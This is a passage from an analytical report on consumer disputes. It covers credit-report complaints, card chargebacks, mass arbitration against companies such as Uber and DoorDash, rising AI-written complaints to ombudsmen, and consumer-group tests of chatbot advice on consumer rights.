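Experian's latest relief rate looks too low even by the industry's own estimate that 5% of complaints are legitimate. If fewer than 1% get relief, at least four out of five legitimate complaints fail. This assumes that Experian receives a typical mix of complaints and labels its responses correctly. The second assumption is doubtful because the CFPB says companies have used different definitions of relief. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, where some may still succeed out of public view.

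### New barriers to complaining

The CFPB changed its website in early 2026 after lobbying by the credit bureaus. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* describes three new pages of instructions and a requirement that consumers attest that their complaints are true. Consumers must now dispute an error with the bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The agency told WABI that reminding people of the legal process would help more of them.

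In June 2026, the CFPB announced a new manual for companies and two-factor authentication, which requires users to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It also plans to check addresses and is considering a new response category for users who appear to abuse the system.

Identity checks, such as verifying a phone number, should stop bots from filing complaints under invented names. They won't stop a credit-repair firm from disputing a real customer's valid debts with her permission, because they don't check whether she paid her bills.

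Requiring consumers to dispute an error with the bureau first is reasonable in principle, since the bureau should have a chance to correct its own mistake. But the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the bureau reports that the consumer skipped this step, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*, and the bureau's records may not settle whether the consumer did. The CFPB found that about 90% of consumers say they have already disputed the problem, but Equifax has recently confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian has usually confirmed earlier disputes at a higher rate than consumers report them.

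Some consumers must be claiming to have filed disputes they never filed, or the bureaus must be failing to find disputes they received, and probably both are happening. A receipt number that consumers could enter on the CFPB's form would settle most of these disagreements, and it would burden honest consumers less than having to prove their case again.

### How a chargeback works

A customer disputes a card charge by telling the bank that issued her card that she didn't authorise the charge, never received the goods, received something different from what she ordered, or was billed again after cancelling. If the bank accepts the claim under the card network's rules, it takes the money back from the merchant through the merchant's bank. This reversal is called a chargeback.

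US law gives credit-card holders at least 60 days after the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles, up to 90 days. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own rules, which often give the customer more time and set a separate deadline for the merchant.

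The merchant can accept the chargeback or send evidence against it. What it has to prove depends on the complaint:

| Customer's claim | Evidence that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| She didn't authorise the payment | Records linking her to the purchase, such as earlier undisputed orders from the same account |
| The goods never arrived | Proof of delivery to the agreed address |
| The goods were faulty or not as described | The original description, photographs and messages with the customer |
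| She had cancelled the subscription | The terms she accepted and evidence that she kept using the service |

The customer's bank, which wants to keep the customer's business, reviews this evidence and decides whether to restore the merchant's payment. If the two banks disagree, the card network can make a final decision, and the losing side usually pays extra fees.

A merchant that loses a dispute gives up the sale and often the goods, and usually owes its bank a fee. The customer's bank normally bears the cost of fraud for in-person payments with a chip card, but the merchant usually does for online purchases.

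Small charges are often not worth defending for a merchant. Suppose a merchant has a 40% chance of recovering a disputed $60 payment but would spend $25 of staff time on the evidence. It can expect to recover $24, so it saves a dollar by giving up, even if it is sure the charge was valid. Merchants also have to keep their dispute rates low, because card networks can impose extra costs on those with too many chargebacks. Some will refund a doubtful claim just to keep it off their dispute record.

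Customers don't always win these disputes. People who complained to the CFPB about credit-card billing disputes said banks typically sided with merchants, even when customers had supplied documents. Their problems included returns that merchants hadn't credited, charges higher than the receipt and payments made by identity thieves. Some banks changed their decision after investigating further.

Complaints to a regulator come mostly from people who lost their disputes, so they can't show how often banks favour merchants. But they do show that some valid disputes succeed only on a second or third attempt. Card companies reported about $20.7 million in monetary relief for all kinds of credit-card complaints in 2025, or roughly $1,800 for each complaint that brought money, which is easily enough to justify sending an automated letter.

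### Valid charges and invented damage

Merchants use the term "friendly fraud" for disputes of valid charges. The name is misleading because it covers honest mistakes as well as theft. A customer may not recognise the company name on her statement, or may not know that her son bought a game. An AI agent that searches her account for suspicious charges could make the same mistakes, and could file the dispute before she could ask her son.

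There is no official US count of false disputes. The estimates come mostly from merchants and from companies that sell them fraud-prevention software, both of which have reasons to present the problem as large. Estimates also depend on how false disputes are defined. A merchant that receives 100 disputes, contests the 50 for which it has the best evidence and wins 20 could report that 20% of all disputes were false, or 40% of those it contested. If it counts every dispute it believes was false, including those it lost or didn't contest, the figure could be higher still.

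AI-made images raise a similar problem for refunds. Retailers often ask for a photograph of a broken or spoiled item, and may refund a cheap one without asking for it back because shipping would cost more than the item is worth. These photographs used to be reasonable evidence because most people couldn't fake one convincingly, but now they can with an image generator. No public body counts refund claims backed by false images, so retailers depend largely on vendors for estimates of how common they are. A percentage increase reported by a vendor means little without the original number of claims.

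Software that detects AI images can also lead retailers to reject honest customers. If 200 out of 10,000 damage claims include a fake photograph, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, it will flag 180 false claims and 490 genuine ones. A retailer that refused every flagged claim would reject more than two honest customers for every fraud it stopped. It would do better to ask for the item back when a claim is flagged.

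### Telling valid disputes from false ones

Bureaus and merchants sometimes give in to false disputes and reject valid ones. It would take an independent audit to find out how often.

For credit reports, an auditor could take a random sample of disputes and compare each entry with the lender's original contract and payment records. In cases of alleged identity theft, the auditor could also check who received the money and who made the payments. The auditor would need to report both the share of valid disputes that led to a correction and the share of false ones that led to a deletion. A bureau could improve either rate while worsening the other by deleting more or fewer entries.

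The audit should also record who prepared each dispute. Stricter checks on credit-repair software firms would make sense if their letters made false claims more often than consumers' own. If the letters were equally accurate, the bureaus would have less reason to reject those that look mass-produced. It would also help to track how many deleted entries later return, since an entry that a lender can certify as accurate a month later was probably accurate when it was deleted.

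Card disputes are harder to audit, because delivery records show that a parcel arrived but not what was inside. Returned goods are better evidence than photographs, although the customer might send back a different item. For digital services, usage records can show that someone kept using the account after the supposed cancellation, but not always that it was the cardholder. Some disputes would remain uncertain, and a sound estimate of fraud would have to report them separately instead of counting them all as false.

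## Mass arbitration claims

Since 2018, websites and law firms have filed small arbitration claims against companies by the thousand, a practice known as mass arbitration. A $60 claim can cost a company thousands of dollars in fees, much of it due before anyone has considered the merits.

### Why the company pays

Arbitration is a private hearing before a paid arbitrator, used instead of a court. *How to Avoid Mass Arbitration Claims*, an article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, lists telephone, finance and travel companies among those that rely on arbitration for customer disputes. According to a figure quoted in the article, broad arbitration agreements cover more than 60% of US online retail sales.

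Companies wanted arbitration largely because it let them avoid class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that had stopped companies from making customers give up class actions. Companies could then insist on a separate hearing for each customer, and hardly anyone asked for one. The Indiana Lawyer's *Online provider FairShake helps consumers maneuver arbitration process* cites an analysis that found about 10,000 resolved arbitrations, compared with an estimated 80 million or more eligible claims from consumers and employees.

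A customer who had to pay an arbitrator thousands of dollars to recover $60 would have no practical remedy. Courts tolerate forced arbitration only because the company guarantees to pay the fees, according to *Forced arbitration* by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents claimants. The two main arbitration bodies, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and JAMS, therefore charge the business most of the cost. Opening a case may cost the business a couple of thousand dollars, plus fees for administration and the arbitrator, according to National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), written by lawyers who defend companies.

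### FairShake and the law firms

Teel Lidow, a lawyer and entrepreneur, founded FairShake in 2018. He built it to find clients for lawyers, but the lawyers didn't want cases that small, even with software doing the paperwork. FairShake then began helping consumers file for themselves.

Someone filing alone has to find the company's registered agent, send a notice by certified mail, wait, and then submit a second set of forms to the arbitration body. With FairShake, the user types a short description of the problem into its website, and FairShake sends the company a legal demand. If that fails, the user confirms the details and FairShake copies them into the AAA's claim form, filling in the rest with default answers. FairShake's *Terms & Conditions* promise not to edit the user's information and say the company may pay the user's filing fee.

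According to ACC Docket, FairShake uses artificial intelligence and a claim takes five minutes. FairShake's terms describe a simpler system that copies the user's own words, closer to DoNotPay's parking templates than to a chatbot. This avoids hallucination but preserves the user's mistakes, and FairShake gives no legal advice.

Doctor of Credit's *FairShake* lists the service's fee as 20% of any cash or credit and 10% of any reduction in debt, with a minimum of $20 on a successful claim. A customer who recovers a $60 charge therefore keeps $40. According to ACC Docket, each case costs the company she files against almost $5,000, so her leverage is out of proportion to her claim.

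According to *Concerted Arbitration*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, FairShake facilitated tens of thousands of claims. Its users had all sorts of complaints, whereas law firms recruited people with the same complaint so that they could use one legal argument in thousands of cases. Keller Lenkner, a Chicago firm that later became Keller Postman, filed about 40,000 claims against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and more than 12,500 against Uber. The firm's managing partner, Travis Lenkner, told The Indiana Lawyer that this volume allowed it to work for a share of the winnings. Social media advertising made recruitment easy, according to Goodwin's *Mass Arbitration* (2025).

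### The bill for 31,000 claims

In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, Uber waived delivery fees on food orders from Black-owned restaurants. Consovoy McCarthy, a law firm known for challenging affirmative action, recruited customers who had paid for delivery from other restaurants and filed about 31,000 claims of race discrimination. According to the recruiting website, customers in California could get up to $4,000 (TechCrunch, 2020).

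That amount is large for a dispute over a delivery fee, but it matches the minimum that California's civil rights law awards for each violation, regardless of the customer's actual loss. Weir and Rosenthal (2025) set out this rule in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act*, from a later case that the same firm brought against Uber.

The AAA charged Uber in stages. Franklen (2021), in *Uber sues AAA to block $100 million fees in politically motivated arbitration*, gives the opening fees and the projected total, and a later court ruling gives the two invoices for case management:

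| Stage | Claims | Fee per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the cases | About 31,000 | About $140 | About $5 million |
| Managing the first batch | 477 | $1,400 | $667,800 |
| Managing the second batch | 7,771 | $1,400 | $10,879,400 |
| Managing and hearing every case, as Uber projected | About 31,000 | About $3,200 | Nearly $100 million |

The opening fees average slightly more than $140 a claim, perhaps because Uber paid a higher rate on the earliest ones. Each claim would have cost $500 to open without the discount the AAA had already introduced for mass consumer filings.

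If every customer had won $4,000, Uber would have owed $124 million. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, a claim would be worth $400 on its merits. Under the settlement model, Uber would pay up to $3,600 to settle it, because settling would also avoid another $3,200 in fees. Nearly 90% of that payment would be nuisance value. A claim's value on its merits would exceed the fees only if the customer had a better than 80% chance of winning, and this calculation excludes the cost of Uber's own lawyers.

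The law firm could hardly have taken all 31,000 cases to a hearing. It listed 13 lawyers, or one for every 2,400 claims, and Uber said the AAA had only 750 arbitrators in California. But the management fees were due before any hearing, so the firm could pressure Uber just by keeping the cases open.

Uber asked a New York court to block the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) $10.9 million invoice, calling the fees a "ransom". Justice Robert Reed refused in *Uber Tech., Inc. v American Arbitration Assn., Inc* (2021). He saw some common sense in a volume discount, but Uber's contract had required individual cases and the AAA was charging its published price. The AAA had suggested cheaper procedures, such as having one person decide the common questions, but the claimants' law firm had not agreed to them. Reed called the arrangement Uber's "business choice" and did not consider whether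 the discrimination claims had merit.

### DoorDash and the Uber drivers

Some of the best-documented cases involve delivery couriers and drivers, whose contracts had the same kind of arbitration clause as customers' contracts. In 2019, Keller Lenkner filed 6,250 claims against DoorDash for couriers who said it should have treated them as employees. Under the AAA's rules, each courier owed a $300 filing fee and DoorDash owed $1,900 per claim, which came to nearly $12 million for the company. DoorDash refused to pay, saying the filings had significant deficiencies, and the AAA closed the cases.

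In February 2020, federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Abernathy v. DoorDash* that the company must arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers. The filing fees for that group came to $9.5 million, according to Keller Postman. An employment lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer estimated that arbitrators' fees could add more than $300 million, or about $60,000 per courier.

DoorDash had also asked Alsup to wait while it tried to settle a class action covering some of the same couriers, although its contract barred them from bringing one. "This hypocrisy will not be blessed," he wrote. Meanwhile, DoorDash had started moving couriers to another arbitration body, CPR, which had drafted new rules for mass claims with comments from DoorDash's lawyers.

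More than 60,000 Uber drivers had filed similar claims or said they would, and Uber chose to settle with most of them. In May 2019 the company put the cost of settling with a "large majority" at $146 million to $170 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles 'Majority' of Arbitrations for at Least $146M* (2019) and CNN (2019). Spread over 60,000 people, that is about $2,400 to $2,800 each before lawyers' fees.

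Filing fees can't explain the whole settlement amount. They were up to $1,500 per claim, or $90 million for 60,000 drivers, according to Uber's prospectus as reported by Staffing Industry Analysts. But Outten & Golden estimated the full cost of arbitrating at around $600 million, so Uber could have settled just to avoid later fees. Uber's agreement to pay $20 million to drivers who had not signed arbitration agreements is better evidence that the claims had some merit, because those drivers could not have cost Uber arbitration fees.

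By June 2021, other companies, including Amazon, had abandoned arbitration and were returning customer disputes to court, according to Techdirt's *Corporations Are Being Forced To Take Consumer Complaints Back To Court* (2021). Companies that do this avoid arbitration fees on future disputes, but their customers can bring class actions again.

### Weak claims or an unwelcome bill

Companies' defenders regard mass arbitration as extortion. In *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023), the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, calculated that 5,000 identical claims would cost a business over $13 million immediately and another $9.5 million to get rulings. It argued that these costs force the company to settle or abandon arbitration, however weak the claims.

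The law professor Myriam Gilles (2024) told the US Senate that mass arbitration forces companies to keep their promise to pay for individual hearings. The companies wrote that promise and benefited for years because so few people asked for a hearing. It is therefore fair to make them pay for the hearings, but this doesn't show that the claimants deserved a settlement.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received 92 mass arbitrations in 2024, comprising about 280,000 individual claims. Of the consumer cases in mass arbitrations that closed that year, 59% were settled, 30% were dismissed and only 1% ended in an arbitrator's award. Consumers who won an award received an average of $10,131, but too few cases got that far for the average to indicate much about the rest.

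McTigue and Slawe (2025), who defend companies in these cases, argue in *The AAA's Infographic and the Continued Abuse of Mass Arbitration* that the shortage of awards suggests the merits are irrelevant. They say most threats end in a settlement before anyone files, which would make sense because a company can't save fees it has already paid. They also describe AAA staff listing every possible fee at the first meeting and then asking whether the parties want to try mediation.

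The 59% settlement rate does not by itself show that the claims were weak. FairShake's *As Companies Limit Consumer Lawsuits, Their Official Alternative Has Yet to Gain* reports the same rate for the first quarter of 2019, when the AAA resolved just 895 consumer cases. Fees also put pressure on companies to settle individual cases, so neither figure shows how many claims had merit.

The DoorDash ruling offers some evidence of poor screening. Of the 5,879 couriers, 869, or 15%, had not supplied the details needed to show that they had accepted the arbitration agreement, and Alsup refused to send their claims to arbitration. They may still have worked for DoorDash. The company also questioned whether Keller Lenkner had permission to act for some of the others. Alsup left that question to the AAA, but ruled that the law firm would have to reimburse DoorDash's fees and legal costs if it had overstated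 its authority.

McTigue and Slawe go further and ask whether lawyers file claims for people who are dead, fictitious, under age or not bound by any agreement with the company, but they give no numbers or cases. The suspicion is reasonable, because a law firm paid by results has a reason to sign up as many people as possible when each name adds to the company's bill. An arbitration body could test it by checking a random sample of claimants against the company's customer records and asking each one whether they had agreed to file.

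### Fee cuts, batches and the Live Nation ruling

In 2024, the AAA and JAMS issued new or revised rules for mass claims. The AAA's rules apply once the same firm or coordinated firms file 25 claims against a company, and JAMS's apply at 75. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argues in *Forced Arbitration More Outrageous than Ever* (2025) that the changes shift costs from corporations to individuals. The National Law Review says companies still face enormous pressure.

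The AAA revised its consumer rules again in May 2025. Claims under $25,000 now proceed on documents alone unless a party asks for a hearing and the arbitrator agrees one is necessary. The AAA can also combine several claims by the same party under the same contract. National Law Review expects this to reduce the fees for large filings, but the rule it describes would not combine claims from thousands of customers.

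Companies have rewritten their contracts as well. A bellwether clause sends a few claims to arbitration first and holds back the rest, and both sides then use the results to negotiate. If Uber had arbitrated 20 test cases at $3,200 each, it would have paid $64,000 before negotiating over the others. A batching clause groups similar claims and may require the groups to be arbitrated one at a time. At 100 claims every six months, 31,000 claims would take 155 years.

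The most important ruling on such clauses came in October 2024, in a lawsuit by ticket buyers against Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster over alleged anticompetitive practices. The companies had tried to move the case to New Era ADR, an arbitration provider. New Era advertised itself as protection against mass arbitration, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions*.

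The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce the agreement. It called New Era's rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory", as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Holds Arbitration Agreement with Certain Mass Arbitration Protocols Unenforceable* (2024) reports. One law firm's summary, *Heckman v. Live Nation*, explains that decisions in test cases could govern the claims of people who had no chance to take part in those cases or even read the decisions. The court also objected to the limits on gathering evidence, how arbitrators were chosen and the restricted right of appeal. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal in October 2025, so the customers could continue their suit and seek class-action status, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025).

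The ruling left some ways of grouping claims legal. In 2025, the same court let JAMS combine more than 100,000 identical privacy claims against an entertainment company into one arbitration, which avoided potential filing fees of over $12 million. The judges noted that the claimants had repeatedly rejected arbitrators, and concluded that the claimants were using the fees to force a settlement. Combining the claims resembles the class actions that companies had adopted arbitration to avoid. It is fairer than making people wait in batches, because it removes most of the pressure to settle just to avoid fees but still gives everyone a decision.

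Lower courts are still deciding which clauses are acceptable. A federal judge in California upheld one bellwether clause in July 2025, partly because the customer could have opted out of arbitration once a mass filing began. In October, another judge criticised a clause that offered no relief from unreasonable delays. Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents claimants, writes in *The Advocate* (2025) that companies are also using small-claims provisions to weaken mass arbitration. A company avoids the arbitration fees when a dispute moves to small claims court.

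Courts have become less willing to make companies pay arbitration fees. In September 2025, the federal appeals court in New York overturned an order that X Corp., formerly Twitter, pay over $10 million in fees for a mass arbitration by employees. The court held that arbitrators must decide disputes over fees. Another appeals court had already reversed an order requiring Samsung to arbitrate with tens of thousands of claimants and pay all the American Arbitration Association's fees.

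The AAA may close claimants' cases if the company doesn't pay the fees, as it did with the DoorDash couriers. Under a California law that took effect in 2020, if a company is more than 30 days late with the fees, the customer can take her claim to court or seek an order for arbitration at the company's expense. In 2025, the state's Supreme Court reduced the automatic penalties for late payment, according to an article by the law firm O'Melveny that advises companies facing mass claims.

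## AI-written complaints to ombudsmen

A company that faces thousands of arbitration claims can settle to avoid the fees, but an ombudsman has to read each complaint, hear the company's side and decide what is fair. When a chatbot stretches a two-page complaint to twenty pages, the ombudsman's staff do much of the extra work, and other complainants wait longer.

Ombudsmen know little about how many people use AI to write complaints, and none appears to have published a comparison of outcomes with and without AI.

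### Why complaints are rising

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes with banks, insurers and other financial firms. It expects 228,600 new complaints in the year to March 2027, 15% more than it budgeted for, and 273,100 the year after, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service names living costs and consumers' growing use of AI among the causes. It says the increase runs across products and types of complaint, a pattern that either cause would produce.

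Earlier figures from the same service fit the AI explanation less well. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), described a clear rise over the previous year in consumers using AI to write to the service. Yet total complaints had fallen to 47,300 between October and December 2025, roughly the 2023–24 level, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after 'extraordinary demand'*.

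Two other changes had outweighed the effect of AI. Complaints about commission on car loans fell from 14,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to about 400 a year later, after the regulator paused the handling of these cases. The service had also begun charging professional representatives, such as claims management companies. The forecast for 2026–27 works out at about 57,000 complaints a quarter, a fifth more than at the end of 2025, and AI may account for some of the increase.

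The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received 37% more complaints in 2025–26 than the year before. Its figures show where part of the increase came from:

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 10,447 | 14,259 | 3,812 |
| Complaints accepted | 7,203 | 8,412 | 1,209 |
| Accepted, residential conveyancing | 2,153 | 3,039 | 886 |
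| Accepted, all other areas | 5,050 | 5,373 | 323 |

Accepted complaints about conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling a home, rose 41%, while those in all other areas together rose about 6%. Family law complaints rose 2%. AI doesn't explain this difference, because divorcing couples can use the same chatbots as home buyers. The ombudsman blames the conveyancing complaints on delays, poor communication and problems with registering the property after completion.

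That still leaves about 2,600 extra complaints that the ombudsman received but did not accept. Today's Conveyancer reports that the number of cases awaiting assessment fell over the year, from 3,275 to 2,767. If that figure includes complaints waiting to be accepted, the ombudsman must have turned many of the extra ones away because they came too early or fell outside its powers.

Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the Welsh public services ombudsman's legal director told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that AI tools were giving people wrong information about the office's powers. The legal director also described a problem with people complaining to the ombudsman before they had raised the matter with the public body itself. Chatbots could well be responsible for such complaints.

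The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against EU institutions, received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, up 54%, and said chatbots were directing more people to it, The Brussels Times reports. It opened 492 inquiries, up only 19%. The additional complaints may have been weaker or outside its remit, or its staff of about 75 may have lacked the time to open more inquiries.

Complaints were rising well before chatbots. The Legal Ombudsman received 6,349 in 2019–20, and the number had grown by 65% before last year's jump. *Record number of complaints made to Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that complaints to Ireland's financial ombudsman rose 13% in 2025 to a record 7,004, and does not mention AI. The UK's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. *Property complaints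 surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) explains that new rights for renters contributed to that increase along with AI.

Other complaint bodies have not separated the causes of rising complaints either. In late 2025, complaints to the solicitors' regulator were 80% higher than a year earlier and complaints about barristers were 27% higher, according to Mondaq's *AI Led Complaints In The Disciplinary Context*. Neither regulator could say why, and neither could the Legal Ombudsman, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints*. The blog post *Generative complaints* collected three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaint bodies and found a broad upward trend. None of these bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

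### How many complaints involve AI

The Financial Ombudsman Service's only published measurement comes from Harris, who reports that in a small sample, up to a third of replies to its initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. He doesn't give the sample size or explain how staff identified AI use. The sample also covered only replies to assessments, which people are most likely to write at length when they have just been told they are losing, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to all 228,600 complaints.

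The Legal Ombudsman's research, published in October 2026, found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026). Over half of the complainants the Ombudsman surveyed said they had used an AI tool. The survey result is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot AI writing, but a person who only asked ChatGPT where to complain might also have answered yes.

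Chatbot use is lower among people with legal problems in general. Research by the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab found that one in six people who had a legal dispute in the past two years had discussed it with a chatbot or used one to draft complaints (summarised in New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos*, 2026).

Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that the Legal Ombudsman's research found AI more likely to discourage people from complaining than to encourage them. This is compatible with a high share of AI-written complaints. Suppose 1,000 unhappy clients consult a chatbot, and 300 of them would have complained anyway. If the chatbot's answers lead 80 of those 300 not to complain and 50 of the other 700 to complain, the ombudsman receives 270 complaints instead of 300, all involving AI.

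If that account is right, AI reduced the number of complaints, and something else must have caused the 37% rise. Discouraging hopeless complaints saves everyone time, but chatbots may also have discouraged clients with good cases, who would not appear in an ombudsman's figures.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurement because staff tend to recognise AI by its faults. The National Law Review lists the usual signs as excessive length, repetition, stiff legal language, doubtful citations and a lack of specific facts. A short, accurate complaint that a chatbot has tidied up shows none of these. Suppose 100 complaints are written with AI, of which 60 are clear and 40 are bad. If staff recognise 36 of the bad ones but only 6 of the clear ones, they will think six in seven AI-written complaints are bad, when the true share is two in five.

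In a poll of almost 160 managers of UK doctors' practices, only 7% said they had never encountered an AI-generated complaint, and 45% said such complaints were adding to their workload, according to LBC's *GPs receiving 20-page complaints from patients ‘generated by AI’*. The managers can judge their own workload, but they can't know how many brief and polite letters also came from a chatbot. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, says most complaints to councils are now around ten times as long as the old two pages, Media Drum World reports. Her estimate has a similar weakness because it is based on what council lawyers tell her, not on a measured sample.

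Detection software isn't a safe alternative for individual cases. Shakespeare Martineau calls it unreliable and warns that it may be unfair to people who are disabled, neurodivergent or writing in a second language. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the complaint is justified. Reana Steyn, who runs South Africa's National Financial Ombud Scheme, said a program had rated one complaint "97% AI-generated", according to iAfrica, but the bank could still have been in the wrong.

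### Invented laws and cases

Hallucinations are easier to document than AI use, because a reader can check whether a citation exists. Harris says the Financial Ombudsman Service has received fabricated laws, misquoted regulations and invented versions of its own past decisions. In the most extreme complaint, 37 of 39 references were AI-generated and irrelevant, according to 72news.ru, which relays a Financial Times report. James Dipple-Johnstone of the ombudsman service said the added material sometimes obscured the point of the complaint.

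Many of the errors involve real law from the wrong place or time. In Bowles's *When AI writes the complaint*, a UK information lawyer describes letters that rely on the statutes of US states or on EU law that no longer applies in Britain. Steyn reports invented cases and incorrect legislation in complaints of 150 to 200 pages.

These mistakes are less dangerous than they would be in court, because an ombudsman seeks a fair result and doesn't require the consumer to prove a point of law. A person whose bank failed to refund a stolen payment can win without citing anything. But checking 39 references at five minutes each would take staff more than three hours, for a complaint that might have needed only half a page.

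Some of the worst documents come from paid representatives. Harris describes claims management companies and legal representatives who answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages containing many errors. Consumers who pay for such a reply may be giving up part of their compensation and also delaying it. The service is sharing information about this with the regulators of financial firms and solicitors, who can discipline professionals, though not consumers, for bad work.

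Steyn told a conference in March 2026 that financial institutions were also using AI to write their replies, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*. When both sides use AI, an ombudsman has to check two sets of machine-written arguments before getting to the facts.

### Whether AI users win more often

A radio interviewer asked Steyn in how many cases AI had improved a complainant's chances, and she answered "none, as far as I am aware". This is the bluntest statement on the subject from any ombudsman, but she did not cite any study. To know that AI had helped nobody, she would need to know how the same people would have fared without it, and which other complainants had used AI without it showing in their letters.

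Some AI users must have won, since many complainants do. In 2024 her scheme and its predecessors decided for the consumer in about half of credit complaints, 25% of life insurance complaints, 21% of banking complaints and 12% of other insurance complaints. Because success rates vary by product, comparing AI users' success rate with everyone else's would mislead if the two groups complained about different products.

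The Legal Ombudsman found poor service in 72% of the complaints it investigated in 2025–26, which is indirect evidence that AI has not filled its caseload with baseless complaints. The figure covers only complaints that passed the earlier stages, however, so it is weak evidence about those the ombudsman turned away.

Accepted complaints about immigration and asylum rose 49%, and the ombudsman found poor service in 70% of those it investigated, down eight points. But it investigated only about 56, so the drop amounts to four or five cases and could easily be chance.

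Legal Futures' *New approach to client complaints may be needed in age of AI* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, expects AI-assisted complaints to be harder to settle early, based on "anecdotal evidence". The ombudsman's overall rate of early resolution has not fallen so far. It rose from 49% to 51% of complaints in 2025–26, although AI-written complaints could still be harder to settle than the others.

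The best evidence that AI helps is still Shin and colleagues' finding that likely AI-written complaints to the US financial regulator won relief more often, but this may not hold for ombudsmen. In the US process, the company decides what to offer, while an ombudsman's investigator has both sides' documents and no money at stake, so polished writing should matter less. Clear writing could still help an investigator find the relevant payment or date.

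An ombudsman could study how AI use affects complaint results at little cost. It could ask people on the complaint form whether they used AI and for what, then compare results within each product, separating those who paid a representative. Some people would conceal their use, and AI users would still differ from other complainants in other ways. The ombudsman could avoid both problems by offering a drafting tool to a random half of complainants and comparing their results with the other half's.

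### Testing chatbots on consumer rights

Which?, the UK consumer organisation, has tested the advice itself. In September 2025 it put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the answers. In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five of them 15 questions about personal finance:

| Tool | September 2025, 40 questions | 2026, 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
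| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

The markers combined accuracy with clarity, relevance, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", such as warning people to get professional advice, so ChatGPT's score of 64% is not the share of questions it got right. In the 2026 test, Which? also published separate accuracy scores, ranging from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results, answered only 28 of the 40 questions in the first test, and Which? adjusted the score to allow for this.

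When asked about slow broadband, Meta AI and Google's summaries said that a customer could leave any contract without penalty. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that this right exists only with providers that have signed up to a voluntary code. A customer who believed the answer might cancel and receive a bill for leaving early. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract.

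Other errors would lead people to give up money. All the tools suggested that a passenger could get compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. In fact, to avoid paying, the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption, and it may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger there on time. A passenger who believed the chatbot might drop a valid claim after the airline's first refusal.

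Which? also planted mistakes in some questions. When it asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance (a tax-free savings limit that was really £20,000), ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice based on the wrong figure. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. This matters for complaints because people describing a dispute are often mistaken about their rights, and a chatbot that doesn't correct them will base the letter on the mistake.

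In the 2026 test, ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and, when asked about lost pensions, suggested an advice service that had closed. Copilot and Google's summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When Which? didn't specify the UK in a question about travel insurance, three of the tools included information irrelevant to British customers. A complainant can prevent this error by naming the country in the prompt, but she may not realise she needs to.

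All five tools included in both tests scored lower in the second, but the questions and marking scheme had changed, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the tools got worse. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. This is a fair criticism of the rankings, because a single answer marked 60 points lower would cut a tool's average by 4 points, half the gap between first and last place. OpenAI said its own tests with web search switched on gave different results.

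The tests also don't show how much newer models have improved. OpenAI responded to the first test by citing GPT-5 and to the second by citing GPT-5.5, and AI companies have released more models since. To measure progress, someone would have to put the same 40 questions to the current free and paid versions and mark the answers the same way.

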